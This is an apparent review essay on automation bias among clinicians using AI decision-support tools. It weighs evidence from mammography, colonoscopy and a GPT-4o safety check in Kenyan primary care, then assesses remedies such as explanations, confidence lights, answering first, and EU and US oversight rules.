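Experiments on automation bias usually last an hour or two, include far more wrong advice than doctors would see in a clinic, and put no patients at risk. Any of these conditions could change how carefully doctors check the advice. Records of ordinary care don't have these problems, but few studies use them. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that most measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients.

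Records show what a doctor decided but not what she would have decided without the software, so a wrong diagnosis that matches the software's may be a coincidence. Omission errors are even harder to find because the notes don't show where a warning should have appeared. Researchers therefore have to compare doctors who had the software with doctors who didn't, or log the software's advice without showing it to doctors.

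### Mammography registries

American regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, after studies in which it marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined CAD in ordinary screening, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study.

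At the seven facilities that adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women hardly changed. Commission errors would look roughly like this in a registry, although some of the false alarms may have come from radiologists still getting used to the software.

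*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) used records from a later period, when computer-aided detection (CAD) was routine. In these records, 271 radiologists read 625,625 mammograms from 323,973 women. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

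Some of these radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). That fits the omission errors in the mammography experiments. But nobody assigned CAD at random, so the women whose mammograms were read with it may have differed from those whose mammograms were read without it, and the confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

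The rarity of cancer in screening may be one reason for the gap between the laboratory and the clinic. With about five cancers per 1,000 women, nearly all of CAD's marks are false. A radiologist who dismisses false marks all day may also dismiss a true one, while still taking some reassurance from a mammogram with no marks.

### Modern AI in breast screening

Modern AI has done much better than CAD. In MASAI, the Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI also decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, and most women with low scores had one reader instead of two. The radiologists' workload fell by 44%. A cancer that the AI scored as low-risk therefore had one fewer person looking for it, so this was a fairly demanding test. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

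| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The improvement in the bottom row comes almost entirely from the top row. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening round. Since the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis.

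For cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could be anywhere from about a third fewer of these cancers to nearly a fifth more, so the trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers but not a small one.

Some of these cancers were invisible on the earlier mammogram, some had a high AI score that the radiologists dismissed, and some were visible but were missed by both the AI and the radiologists. Only the last kind could be omission errors, and a radiologist working without AI would have missed some of those too. To estimate how many, researchers could ask radiologists to reread the earlier mammograms, mixed in with normal ones, without seeing the AI's scores.

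### A language-model safety check in Kenya

The largest study of a language model in live care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read what clinicians typed at each stage of a visit. It then showed them a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell they could open or ignore, or a red alert they had to acknowledge before continuing.

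The users were clinical officers, not specialists, with three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool also reviewed decisions they had already entered, whereas a specialist who asks a language model what is wrong with her patient may not have an answer of her own yet.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what happened when Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Between January and April 2025, clinicians with the tool saw patients in 20,589 visits and those without it in 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The published reductions for the main study period, which began in March, imply roughly these error rates:

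| Physicians found an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% of visits | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These gains are useful, but the physicians rated the notes rather than the care itself. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

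Penda ran the tool silently for the clinicians who didn't have it and logged the alerts they would have seen, which let it compare the two groups. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda then coached its clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending this way fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

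Penda rewarded clinicians partly for agreeing with the software. A visit stays red if the clinician rightly rejects a wrong alert, just as it does if the clinician never reads the alert. By the end, about a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. Unless they never received a wrong alert, they must have followed some wrong alerts or reworded their notes until the alerts cleared. Rewording did not always work. One clinician complained that the tool kept marking injections red even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

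The green ticks could also mislead. When the tool's last response on the diagnosis was green, physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, and for treatment the figure was 33.6%. The silent logs would allow a direct test of whether clinicians relied on the ticks. Researchers could take visits in which the tool's first response was green and compare clinicians who saw the tick with clinicians who didn't. More uncorrected errors among those who saw it would be good evidence of omission errors in live care. (The last response is no use for this, because a clinician with the tool may have earned a green tick by correcting a mistake.)

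Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Reviewers found none in which its advice had caused harm. In three, it failed to prevent an error: a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, an overlooked positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, and a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer. Korom and colleagues treat these visits as unaffected by the tool. That may be right, but a clinician could have skipped looking up the drug because no alert appeared.

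Two patients died after visits in which the tool produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool but may not have seen the alerts, because they did not display reliably in the first weeks.

### Did clinicians follow the harmful advice?

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024 and compare the clinician's note before the advice with the final note. This method is close to the before-and-after method of the experiments, but it uses real patients and errors the model actually made.

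The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%). In 67 of those (58%), the final note at least partly reflected the harmful advice. By contrast, clinicians removed or reduced a risk in only 118 (22%) of the 547 consultations where their first note had raised a safety concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

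Inertia seems a more likely explanation for this result, which taken literally would mean that clinicians did worse than if they had tossed a coin to decide which advice to follow. Agweyu and colleagues audited the harmful recommendations that reviewers had called major and found that in most of them the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's note or had left something out. Such a mistake reaches the final note if the clinician does nothing, whereas removing a risk requires her to change something. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of consultations, which would push the first percentage up and the second one down.

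The 58% therefore combines cases where clinicians adopted wrong advice with cases where they and the model made the same mistake. The shared mistakes still matter, but they are not harmful reversals. The major concerns were also spread unevenly across reviewers, with one raising 10 of the 37. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice.

The same group then tested the newer, automatic version in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool, treated 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After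 adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

A randomised trial measures the net effect of the tool, including any automation bias it causes. This trial rules out a large net harm, but it had too few failures to give much evidence about a small one.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, followed 573 partly and ignored 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 674 of these involved alerts it had not judged unsafe or inappropriate. The main problem with red alerts was therefore under-reliance, as it was for Goddard's GPs.

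A sample of red alerts can't show what clinicians missed when the tool raised no concern. One of the trial's other results is a faint hint of such misses. Clinicians with the tool identified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic, which is plausible. Clinicians may also have relied on the software to find at-risk patients, or the difference may be due to chance, since the trial compared many outcomes without correcting for their number.

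### Detection without AI after getting used to it

If doctors do less of their own searching while AI is on, they might also become worse at it when AI is off. Researchers have looked for this effect most in colonoscopy. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into bowel cancer). Software that marks possible growths on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another. Results in everyday use have been less impressive, as happened with CAD. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies that found no significant benefit.

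Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it for some patients. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

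This isn't complacency in the usual sense, because the endoscopists knew that the software was off and wouldn't mark growths for them. They could have lost some of their skill at recognising adenomas, or picked up a habit of looking around less. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A habit like that might fade within weeks of removing the software, while lost skill might need retraining.

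It is also possible that AI had nothing to do with the fall of six percentage points. The study had no comparison centres that never adopted the software, and the patients before and after were different people. The endoscopists were also busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second three, counting those with AI, and doctors find less when they are hurried. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but a before-and-after comparison can't show which of these caused it.

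In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

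Neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. Among the experienced endoscopists, three got worse and three got better.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced endoscopists did benefit, but they were still learning the procedure, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. The measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which have accounted for much of the software's benefit in randomised trials.

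The two results could also both be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. That would ease worries about permanent damage, but it would be less reassuring for hospitals that intend to keep the software.

Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reported that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion.

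If the Polish fall in detection was real, its effect on patients would depend on how well the software works. In a hypothetical example, patients have 100 adenomas between them, the software marks 90, and the endoscopist finds all of those and 70% of any that are unmarked. She therefore finds seven of the ten that the software missed. If her own detection falls by a fifth, to 56%, she finds five or six of them, which is one or two fewer. If a faulty update then leaves the software marking only 45, she has to find the other 55 herself, and the same decline means she finds about eight fewer. A hospital might not notice that its doctors had become worse at catching the software's errors until the software started making many more of them.

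### What doctors and incident reports can tell

Surveys can show how many specialists consult language models, what they ask and what they think of the answers. They are much less useful for measuring how often specialists follow wrong advice, because doctors who follow it seldom know it is wrong.

Doctors are more likely to know about the mistakes a tool caught than the ones it led them to make. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Njeri, a Penda clinician, about a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed. She called it "something I would have missed on any other day". Her account is good evidence that the tool can help. If the tool had led her to drop a correct diagnosis, she could hardly report it unless someone later told her that she had been right.

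In Korom and colleagues' survey, all the respondents who had the tool said it improved their care. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply. Their answers are also hard to reconcile with how often clinicians had left red alerts unresolved. When Penda showed clinicians their own figures, many were surprised by how they compared with their colleagues.

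Questions about checking probably have the same problem. A specialist who says she always verifies a language model's answer may be thinking of times when she was suspicious. A log of which sources a doctor opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than her estimate. Yet of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust in AI, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

Incident reports and court cases start from a known injury, so they can prove that a doctor followed wrong advice and that this harmed a patient, but not how often it happens. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports in nearly 40,000 visits, or one in about 3,300, while the physicians who rated the notes found a treatment error in about half of visits. The gap is still very large after allowing for the many errors that were probably harmless, such as a needless antibiotic.

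Reports will also tend to miss automation bias in particular. If a clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis from a language model she consulted on her phone, the notes may contain only the diagnosis, and a reviewer would see an ordinary mistake by a doctor. By contrast, if she ignores a correct red alert and the patient dies, reviewers can find the alert in the log.

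## Tests of ways to help doctors catch wrong advice

Anything that makes doctors more suspicious of wrong advice may also make them reject right advice. A test of a remedy therefore has to measure how often doctors reject each kind of advice, with and without the remedy.

In the running example, the system contradicts 75 of the clinician's right answers and gives the right answer in 225 cases she got wrong, and her adoption and resistance rates are both 60%. If a warning raises her resistance rate to 80%, she keeps 15 more right diagnoses. But if it also lowers her adoption rate to 50%, she misses 22 or 23 more corrections and gets fewer diagnoses right overall. To break even here, a remedy has to raise resistance by three percentage points for every point it lowers adoption. A smaller gain in resistance is enough if the system is less accurate, or if the errors that bad advice causes are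 more dangerous than the ones good advice would fix.

Most trials of remedies report a single average score, which combines the two effects.

### Explanations

If doctors could see why an AI reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in their 2023 study of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed nine written cases with chest X-rays, judging pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of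 AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The explanations were images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Clinicians were right in 73% of assessments without AI. With it, their accuracy was roughly as follows:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

The explanations did not lead clinicians to reject correct advice, but they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and that gain may be due to chance. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

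One likely reason is that a marked image shows where a model found its evidence but not what it concluded from it. For example, a model that has learned to predict pneumonia from signs of old age might mark the ribs and spine. A clinician would then have to realise that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, so the prediction is suspect. If the model marked the lungs instead, the image would look reasonable whether or not the diagnosis was right. Jabbour says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that developers still have a lot to do before clinicians can understand from explanations why a model made a decision.

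This result is old for the field. Clinicians took the survey between April 2022 and January 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the AI did not give written explanations. But other work on image explanations is no more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

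The same review praises an experiment with 118 people who weren't medical experts. They understood and trusted an AI more when it showed what changes to an image would change its answer. More trust helps patients only if people trust the correct answers, and the measures the review lists (understanding, trust and satisfaction) don't show whether they did.

A language model can write out the reasons for its advice, which should make bad reasons easier to spot. There is little evidence on whether it does. In one study, seeing ChatGPT-o1's reasoning about rare blood diseases did not help physicians recover from its errors, but the study did not assign the reasoning at random. A better test would give doctors the same right and wrong advice with and without the model's written argument.

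### A traffic light

A warning light signals that advice may be wrong, whereas an explanation leaves the doctor to work that out herself. Qazi and colleagues tested such a light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial released in June 2026. The trial had the same design as the group's first one, with 72 physicians, optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six cases.

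One group also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The second was a numerical rating and a coloured light for that particular recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models. The trial's registry entry gives the rules for the colours:

- **Red:** average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions.
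- **Orange:** average confidence is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models are 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the cues made no difference to the three cases with sound advice, the whole gain came from the flawed ones, where it would be about 15 points. That is roughly half of the 28 points that physicians seem to have lost because of flawed advice in the first trial, though the model and the participants were different. But the cues may also have helped or harmed performance on the sound cases, and the average is compatible with either. An orange light could have reassured physicians who would otherwise have ignored good advice, or a red light could have put others off following it.

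This matters a lot outside the trial, where most advice is correct. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the light gains 15 points in those cases. That adds 0.75 points to the overall average, and a loss of 0.8 points on the other 95% of cases would cancel it.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because one group saw both and the other saw neither. That would have required four groups: no cue, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, and both. The way the cues work suggests that the light is more likely to help, but this is a guess, and the trial didn't test it.

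The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a physician can't use it to identify which recommendation is wrong. It was also misleading in this trial, because the researchers made only half of the recommendations sound, and ChatGPT presumably does far better than that on standard test questions. A physician who took the figure at face value would have trusted the advice too much. The figure may still have helped by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

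### When the other models share the error

The light depends on three models detecting the error. According to the registry entry, the researchers planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also produced the advice. This overlap does little harm when the errors are planted, because they did not come from GPT-5.1 and it could probably detect them, as could the other two models.

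A model's own error is a harder test, because the model that made it will probably rate it highly. The table uses invented confidence ratings and assumes that ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 80%:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error that all three notice | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Red |
| GPT-5.1's own error, which the others notice | 95% | 20% | 20% | 45% | Red |
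| Own error that Claude shares and Gemini doubts slightly | 95% | 95% | 60% | 83% | Orange |
| Own error that all three share | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Orange |

In the last two rows, the physician sees the same orange light that she would see beside most correct advice, because the models will seldom all be 100% confident. The light could then do harm by making it seem that two more advisers agree with a wrong answer. The models could plausibly share an error, because in the study by Zöller and colleagues, models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors.

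The rule for red is also odd because its threshold rises as ChatGPT gets better at the test questions. A right answer with an average confidence of 88% would be orange for a model with 80% accuracy and red for one with 90%.

The trial shows that doctors can use a warning when it is accurate. How well a light would detect a model's own errors is a separate question, which researchers could largely answer without doctors by measuring how often the light turns red when the model is wrong and when it is right.

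### Hiding advice that might mislead

Another option is to withhold some of the advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI did better than most of them, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Advice based on uncertain predictions made them less accurate. Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the cases where its predictions are confident, and that clinicians should read the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure.

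That last condition works only if a doctor's confidence predicts her accuracy well. In the running example, suppose the clinician feels sure in 500 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 480 of them. Hiding the advice in those 500 cases prevents 48 wrong contradictions but also 18 possible corrections. If she is right in only 75% of them, the same as her overall average, it prevents about 38 wrong contradictions but also about 112 possible corrections. The cardiology fellows' confidence was a poor predictor of how well they read ECGs, which is a reason to check that link before adopting the rule.

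### Who goes first

Several researchers have suggested that doctors should commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which is an easy change to make. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using references such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

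Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice. The three-point difference between the orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians did 8.9 points better when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

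This result is only weak evidence against committing first as a way to catch wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87%. When the AI is that good, anything that makes physicians defer to it more will tend to raise their scores, but the same deference would lower their scores if the AI were often wrong.

In the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12 (8% of cases). The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13, on a scale of four points per case. Some of the 12 falls may have come from second thoughts rather than bad advice.

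The best direct evidence on wrong advice is still the small Milan experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong advice about as often whether they read the mammogram before or after seeing the advice. Everett and colleagues cite earlier imaging research in which seeing the AI's output first pulled readers towards it. On the combined evidence, answering before seeing the advice probably makes doctors slightly less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first also added about a minute and a half per case.

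If doctors record an answer before they see the AI's advice, a hospital can count how often in everyday work they adopt the advice and how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Ordinary records seldom allow these counts, and average scores don't reflect this advantage.

### Keeping the doctor's answer from the model

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered first also showed their answers to the AI. The AI's list included all of the physician's diagnoses far more often when the physician went first. Its suggested next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of cases when the physician went first and 24% when the AI did. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. The two groups therefore differed both in whether physicians had committed to an answer first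 and in whether the AI had seen it.

In simulations reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight language models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the right one, it made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include it. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

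Even a modest fall is unfortunate, because doctors most need an independent opinion when their list lacks the right diagnosis. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set to high, repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies that helped. When the clinician's message expressed uncertainty, the three models tested regained the accuracy they had lost and still benefited from good input. The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average rate at which models repeated potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter would also delete any good suggestion that appeared in fewer than half of the runs, such as a rare disease worth testing for.

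A simpler approach is for the doctor to write down her answer and give the model only the facts of the case, so that she can compare her answer with a more independent opinion. Everett and colleagues did not test this as a separate workflow, although a few physicians did it by mistake when they pasted in only the case.

### Advice that states its conditions

Advice can also list the findings that would make it wrong. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that gives several possible treatments, what the doctor must establish before choosing each one, and what to do if a test result rules it out. For example, for a frail patient whose cancer may have returned, the system ranked cautious radiotherapy first but listed the lung tests that could change the plan.

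The researchers asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for nine cases each, three without help, three with a reference search and three with the system. The plans were scored on how fully they met requirements set by senior specialists. The average score was 53.4 points without help, 61.1 with the search and 66.3 with the system.

The system's own plans were shorter than those of physicians who used it, but scored about 19 points higher. This suggests that physicians left out a good deal of correct advice, though some may have considered a point and not bothered to write it down. The comparison doesn't measure how much wrong advice they rejected, so it can't show whether stating the conditions helped them catch errors.

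### Training

Courses on AI are probably the most popular remedy, but these trials provide the least evidence about them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour course. In the nudge trial, cues raised scores among doctors who had at least ten hours of training. Neither trial had an untrained group. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to assign it at random, then give trained and untrained doctors both right and wrong advice. A course that only taught doctors to be suspicious would raise the resistance rate and lower the adoption rate.

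### Rules that rely on a human check

As Gitau (2026) explains in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, the European Union's AI Act already treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight as a condition of its use. Article 14 of the Act mentions automation bias by name. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" and can disregard or override that output.

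These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include most diagnostic software sold as a medical device. A general chatbot that its developer does not sell for medical use may be exempt, even if doctors use it to make diagnoses.

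In the United States, Congress lets software that advises doctors avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision support follows this test. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so the test matters most for tools that work with text.

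Awareness of automation bias may help people resist it, which is the premise of Article 14, but it doesn't tell a doctor which recommendation is wrong, and flawed advice misled even physicians trained in AI. The American test relies on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently, but explanations hardly helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. CORA's dermatologists read the cited passages and still gave up most of their correct answers when a wrong answer seemed to have support.

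Gitau proposes stronger design rules, such as requiring doctors to confirm a recommendation explicitly before it enters the record and making it easy for them to disagree. These ideas are reasonable, but doctors can end up clicking a confirmation button without thinking. Regulators could instead ask developers to test each product with the doctors who will use it, on cases that include the product's own errors, and to publish the adoption and resistance rates. Each developer could then choose its own explanations, warnings or order of work, and hospitals could see whether they helped.
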